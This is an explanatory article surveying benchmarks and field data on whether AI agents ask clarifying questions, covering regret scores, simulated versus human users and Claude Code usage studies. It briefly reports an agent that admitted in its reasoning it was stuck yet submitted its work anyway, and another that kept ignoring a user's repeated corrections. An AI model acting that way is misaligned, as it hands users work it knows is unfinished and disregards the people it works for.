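The maximum is how badly plan x could turn out, and the minimum is the smallest such value over all plans. The regret is zero if one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

They calculate the regret twice, once for an agent that has only the records and once for an agent that has learned all the other hidden facts. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. Three of the hidden facts are:

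| Hidden fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with all other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may take longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

An earlier return time only rules plans out, so the 0.353 means that the shortest feasible plan becomes 35.3% longer. Once the agent has the other facts, the same return time adds only 0.7%, presumably because those facts already force most of the detour. The limit on ride times, by contrast, adds nothing when the agent has only the records, because a best plan already keeps every ride under 25 minutes. Once the other facts change the routes, the limit makes the best plan 14.1% longer. An agent that judges each question on its own would therefore have no reason to ask about the limit at the start, as with Ana's and Ben's locations in the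 earlier example.

Learning a fact has no value if it doesn't change the best decision, even when the fact is very bad news. In the candy task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so its regret is zero. The price of maltose does change the blend, and its regret is 0.093.

The return time of vehicle 2 is a **twin**, a fact that sounds as important as a relevant one but never changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues included 95 twins among the 235 hidden facts. A model that asks about everything should learn twins and relevant facts equally often, while a model that works out what its plan depends on should learn relevant facts more often than twins.

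Twins are a slightly unfair test because the regret compares the records with the truth, which the agent doesn't have when it chooses its questions. For example, asking when Vehicle 2 had to be back may have been reasonable even though the answer turned out not to matter, because a 9:00 deadline could have changed the plan.

### Results for four models

Tang and colleagues tested four recent models, with a language model as the operator:

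| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Relevant facts learned before the initial plan | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Twins learned before the initial plan | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |
| Initial plans infeasible | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| Average loss, initial plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Average loss, final plan | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
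| Average loss if given all facts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

When the models received every fact at the start, 5–28% of their initial plans were infeasible, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information, not from an inability to plan.

The models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins, so they had only a weak preference for relevant facts. That preference disappeared on 17 larger planning problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. These figures come from one run per task, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

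The operator's rules also make the tasks harder than they would be in many workplaces. A real dispatcher would probably answer "Has anything changed today?", a sensible first question when the agent can't tell which of dozens of vehicles, roads and clients might be affected. The benchmark reasonably forbids it, since one reply could reveal every hidden fact. The low scores therefore measure how well models choose specific questions, and a model could do better with a cooperative colleague.

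Rejections helped every model. On the easy and medium tasks, three of the four models ended with an average loss of 0.13 or less. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its average loss over all tasks fell from 0.98 to 0.62, because a rejection shows that the plan is wrong and often which part failed. Scoring only the final plan would hide most of the difference between a model that asks and one that waits for corrections, and it would leave out the operator's effort in checking the wrong plans.

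### Simulated users and people

Most tests of asking use simulated users because thousands of conversations with people would be slow and expensive. To check what difference this makes, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants could see the hidden facts and an automatic check of each plan.

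When an agent proposes a wrong plan, a person might reply "That won't work" without adding that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. People left out the fact needed to correct the plan in 43% of their replies to wrong plans, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user (a language model with a single prompt). An agent talking to the ordinary simulated user can therefore often fix its plan without asking.

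The effect on the plans was smaller than this contrast suggests. With the ordinary simulated user, 48.5% of initial plans and 6.1% of final plans were infeasible, compared with 32.9% and 7.6% with people. The simulated user made the agent look worse before feedback and slightly better after it.

Tang and colleagues then built a simulated user that copies how often people omit facts and how much they write. They used this version for the main results above.

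| | People | Ordinary simulated user | Calibrated simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Final plans that were optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Average loss, final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The calibrated version writes more like a person, but it isn't clearly better at predicting how the agent's plans turn out. Its predicted average loss is closer to the result with people, but its predicted share of optimal plans is further away, and the margins of error overlap in both cases. The 43% figure may not hold in every workplace, because the participants were volunteers acting out a task. A dispatcher whose deliveries depended on the plan might explain the problem more often.

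Larger studies also found that simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. An agent that never asks questions can do well with such users because they volunteer what it needs.

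But lowering every score wouldn't correct for this. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Replacing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many competing models. Simulated users were least accurate at imitating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a benchmark may measure less accurately how well an agent would serve them.

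### Noticing that something is missing

Ask2Decide combines several skills. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates them into noticing that information is missing, asking for it and using the answer. The researchers had a language model shorten 500 reports of software problems, removing details such as error messages. An agent then received either the full report or the short one and could question a simulated user.

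With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the short reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 94% of the short reports, but also on 93% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. A high rate of asking is therefore evidence that a model notices gaps only if the model asks less when nothing is missing.

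These are old models. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested newer ones on 285 tasks that each lacked one or two details, including those that Gulati and colleagues used to study timing. To find out whether a detail mattered, Pu and colleagues ran agents without it and classified the task by whether they always failed, sometimes failed or reliably inferred what was missing. Each cell of the table gives the share of attempts in which the model asked a question, followed by the change in success, in percentage points, when it was able to ask:

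| Model | Online tools | Office tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31 | 48%, +7.1 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1 |

The same model can ask often in one kind of work and rarely in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts with online tools but only 11% of software repairs. It may have had less need to ask during repairs, since it solved 79% of them without answers. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without answers and 91% with them. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing, yet its success rate still differed by a point between the two conditions, so differences of a few points mean little.

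Vague wording can be harder to detect than an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues found that an instruction to use "the file" could lead agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, while deleting the reference sometimes prompted them to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) similarly estimates that clarification raises success 17.4 points more when part of the goal is missing than when the goal is ambiguous. How often models asked also varied substantially with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, so a model's score partly reflects that software.

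The newest models still differ widely in how well they ask. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on 213 tasks involving NFTs, which are digital records of ownership. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of them, but on the 13 tasks that called for a clarifying question, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek on 6. Ten of the 15 models solved at most three of the ten artificial tasks that required asking, although twelve solved over 70% of the artificial tasks that did not. Thirteen tasks are too few to rank the models precisely, but the results show that a model can score well overall and still be weak at asking.

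### Asking for the right thing

In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software repairs. The model can question a simulated coworker, who gives the missing detail if the question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". A model completes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and no attempt can succeed without resolving every gap.

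| | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant | Tasks completed | Completed with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 17% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 35% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 39% | 91% |
| **Software repairs** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24% | 57% | 2% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 52% | 1% | 67% |
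| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 48% | 5% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 9% | 69% |

Completion rates are low partly because each task has several gaps, so a moderate weakness at finding each one is enough to explain a large drop in completed tasks. Suppose a model has a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others. With the average of 3.8 gaps per task, it would resolve all of them in about 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 40% of the time. This is close to the 39% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed.

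The models went wrong in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing a gap, so the option to ask made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro found many gaps in the database tasks but asked broad questions, about two thirds of which were irrelevant. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues attribute to poor alignment with the task, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

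Trinh and colleagues combine the first two columns of the table into a score called Ask-F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of questions that were relevant and R is the share of gaps resolved. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. The score therefore penalises asking too many questions. But like other counts of questions, it doesn't measure how much effort each one takes. It also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if it concerns something outside the prepared list.

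Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in results by the number of questions. With online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 31 points with about 0.8 questions per attempt, while GPT-5.2 gained 32 points with about 1.7. Almost any user would prefer Claude's result. In other cases the ratio can mislead, because a model can raise it by asking only the easiest and most useful question and not asking about other missing information.

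A language model judging the conversations flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also flagged problems with question quality in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts, most often because one message contained several questions. That isn't clearly a fault, because asking for two details at once can be better when each message interrupts the person.

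Models adjusted how often they asked questions when Pu and colleagues described the user's situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The average gain in partial scores fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, but the gain per question rose, so the model seemed to drop the less important questions first. Berant and colleagues found that untrained models didn't adjust to numerical penalties in a prompt, so a description in words may be easier for a model to use.

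The order of questions matters too. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, give the example of a visitor to Mumbai who wants restaurant recommendations and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and so learned about the preference on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, dishes from one region and local festivals, and didn't learn about it until its fifth. Each question followed naturally from the last answer but took the conversation further from what would have changed the recommendation. Both models are small and old, but the problem is general.

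An agent can also avoid some questions by looking for the answers itself. Claude Sonnet 4 examined the code before it asked, and got about as much information with four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about technical details that the person who reported the problem wouldn't know.

### Using the answer

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems with the short reports as with the full ones. DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Poor questions caused only some of the loss. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

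Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models planning puzzles in which a person had stated only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the person expected, which was based on the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. The prompt told the models to list all the person's goals in a single answer. None asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence that they wouldn't ask without that instruction.

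Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models write questions, which another language model answered on the person's behalf. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct goal lists rose from 11–13% to 42–47%, depending on the prompt. In a puzzle about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 43–52% to 32–37%. After Qwen read the answers, 34–40% of its lists included goals the person didn't have, up from 5–6%.

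The simulated person was partly responsible, because it sometimes gave wrong information and at other times listed every goal outright, which left the model nothing to infer. The study covered only fairly small open models, so it doesn't show how the leading models would handle such answers.

Answers that arrive during the work seem harder to use. In the test on freelance software projects described earlier, both models did better when they asked all their questions before coding. Li and colleagues suggest that agents asking questions while coding should keep an explicit record of requirements, and update the record, the plan and the tests whenever an answer overturns an assumption.

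Agents may still make some mistakes after getting clarification. *AM-Bench* estimates that answers to clarifying questions would raise success by about 15 points when part of the goal is unclear and about 8 points when background information is unclear, but would do little to stop agents from breaking the task's constraints.

### Coding agents in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its requests rose faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

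Anthropic's data on Claude Code look better than the benchmark results, but the two measure different things. Of the times Claude Code stopped by itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 13% to clarify a vague request. It also stopped to get passwords or approval. Anthropic notes that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before coding, may affect how often it asks. The data also don't show how often it should have asked and didn't.

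New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it next stops. Experienced users let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, so they had more reason to step in while it was working. Their higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean they were less satisfied.

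The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Applied to the overall interruption rates, that is about 2–3% of turns. A good question might have prevented some of these interruptions. But the figure doesn't include users who waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it in their next message, so it understates how often the agent lacked something it needed.

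Which questions are worth asking also depends on which decisions users make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates, from about 400,000 sessions, that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, each user message led to about ten agent actions. Questions about which file to edit would therefore mostly concern decisions users have already left to the agent, while a wrong assumption about what to build can affect many actions before the user sees it.

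In both studies, Claude classified the sessions, and Anthropic couldn't check most of them by hand for privacy reasons. Other researchers can examine real conversations in public collections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines two such collections, with 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. One of them, *SWE-chat* (2026), sorts users' objections into corrections that supply missing information or a new direction, rejections of the agent's work, and reports that something is broken. In one *SWE-chat* session, a user repeatedly told the agent that it was changing the wrong animation setting. The agent kept changing that setting without checking its assumption, and the session scored 10 out of 100 for success.
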